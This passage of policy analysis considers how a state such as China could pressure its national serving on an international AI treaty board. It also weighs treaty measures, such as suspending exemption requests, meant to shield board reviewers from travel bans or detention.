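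The Chinese engineer may need official permission to attend each meeting. Many Chinese state employees have to hand their passports to their employers, and in 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding the passports of some AI staff. If the engineer lived in China and flew to the board's headquarters for meetings, the government could keep the engineer from attending, as Romania did with Mazilu, by not returning the passport. It could also claim that what the engineer told the board about a Chinese developer was a state secret. Immunity for official statements should cover that, but a Chinese court would probably make the final decision.

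The engineer would be safer working full-time at headquarters and living there with close family. The engineer would then need China's permission only once, before voting on anything. But China could grant it only to people it trusts or whose relatives at home it can pressure. The board could reduce this problem by recruiting Chinese specialists who already live abroad, though China may not regard them as a fair substitute.

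The board could protect its members in a way the UN could not protect Mazilu. The treaty could suspend all exemption requests from a country that detained a reviewer, kept one from travelling or imposed sanctions on one, until an independent panel found that the pressure had stopped. Interfering would then hurt a government that wanted its companies to train new models. The rule would work best against open measures such as travel bans, because the panel could seldom prove why a clearance had lapsed or a job offer had disappeared. A government that cared more about one refusal than about future exemptions could still choose to accept the suspension.
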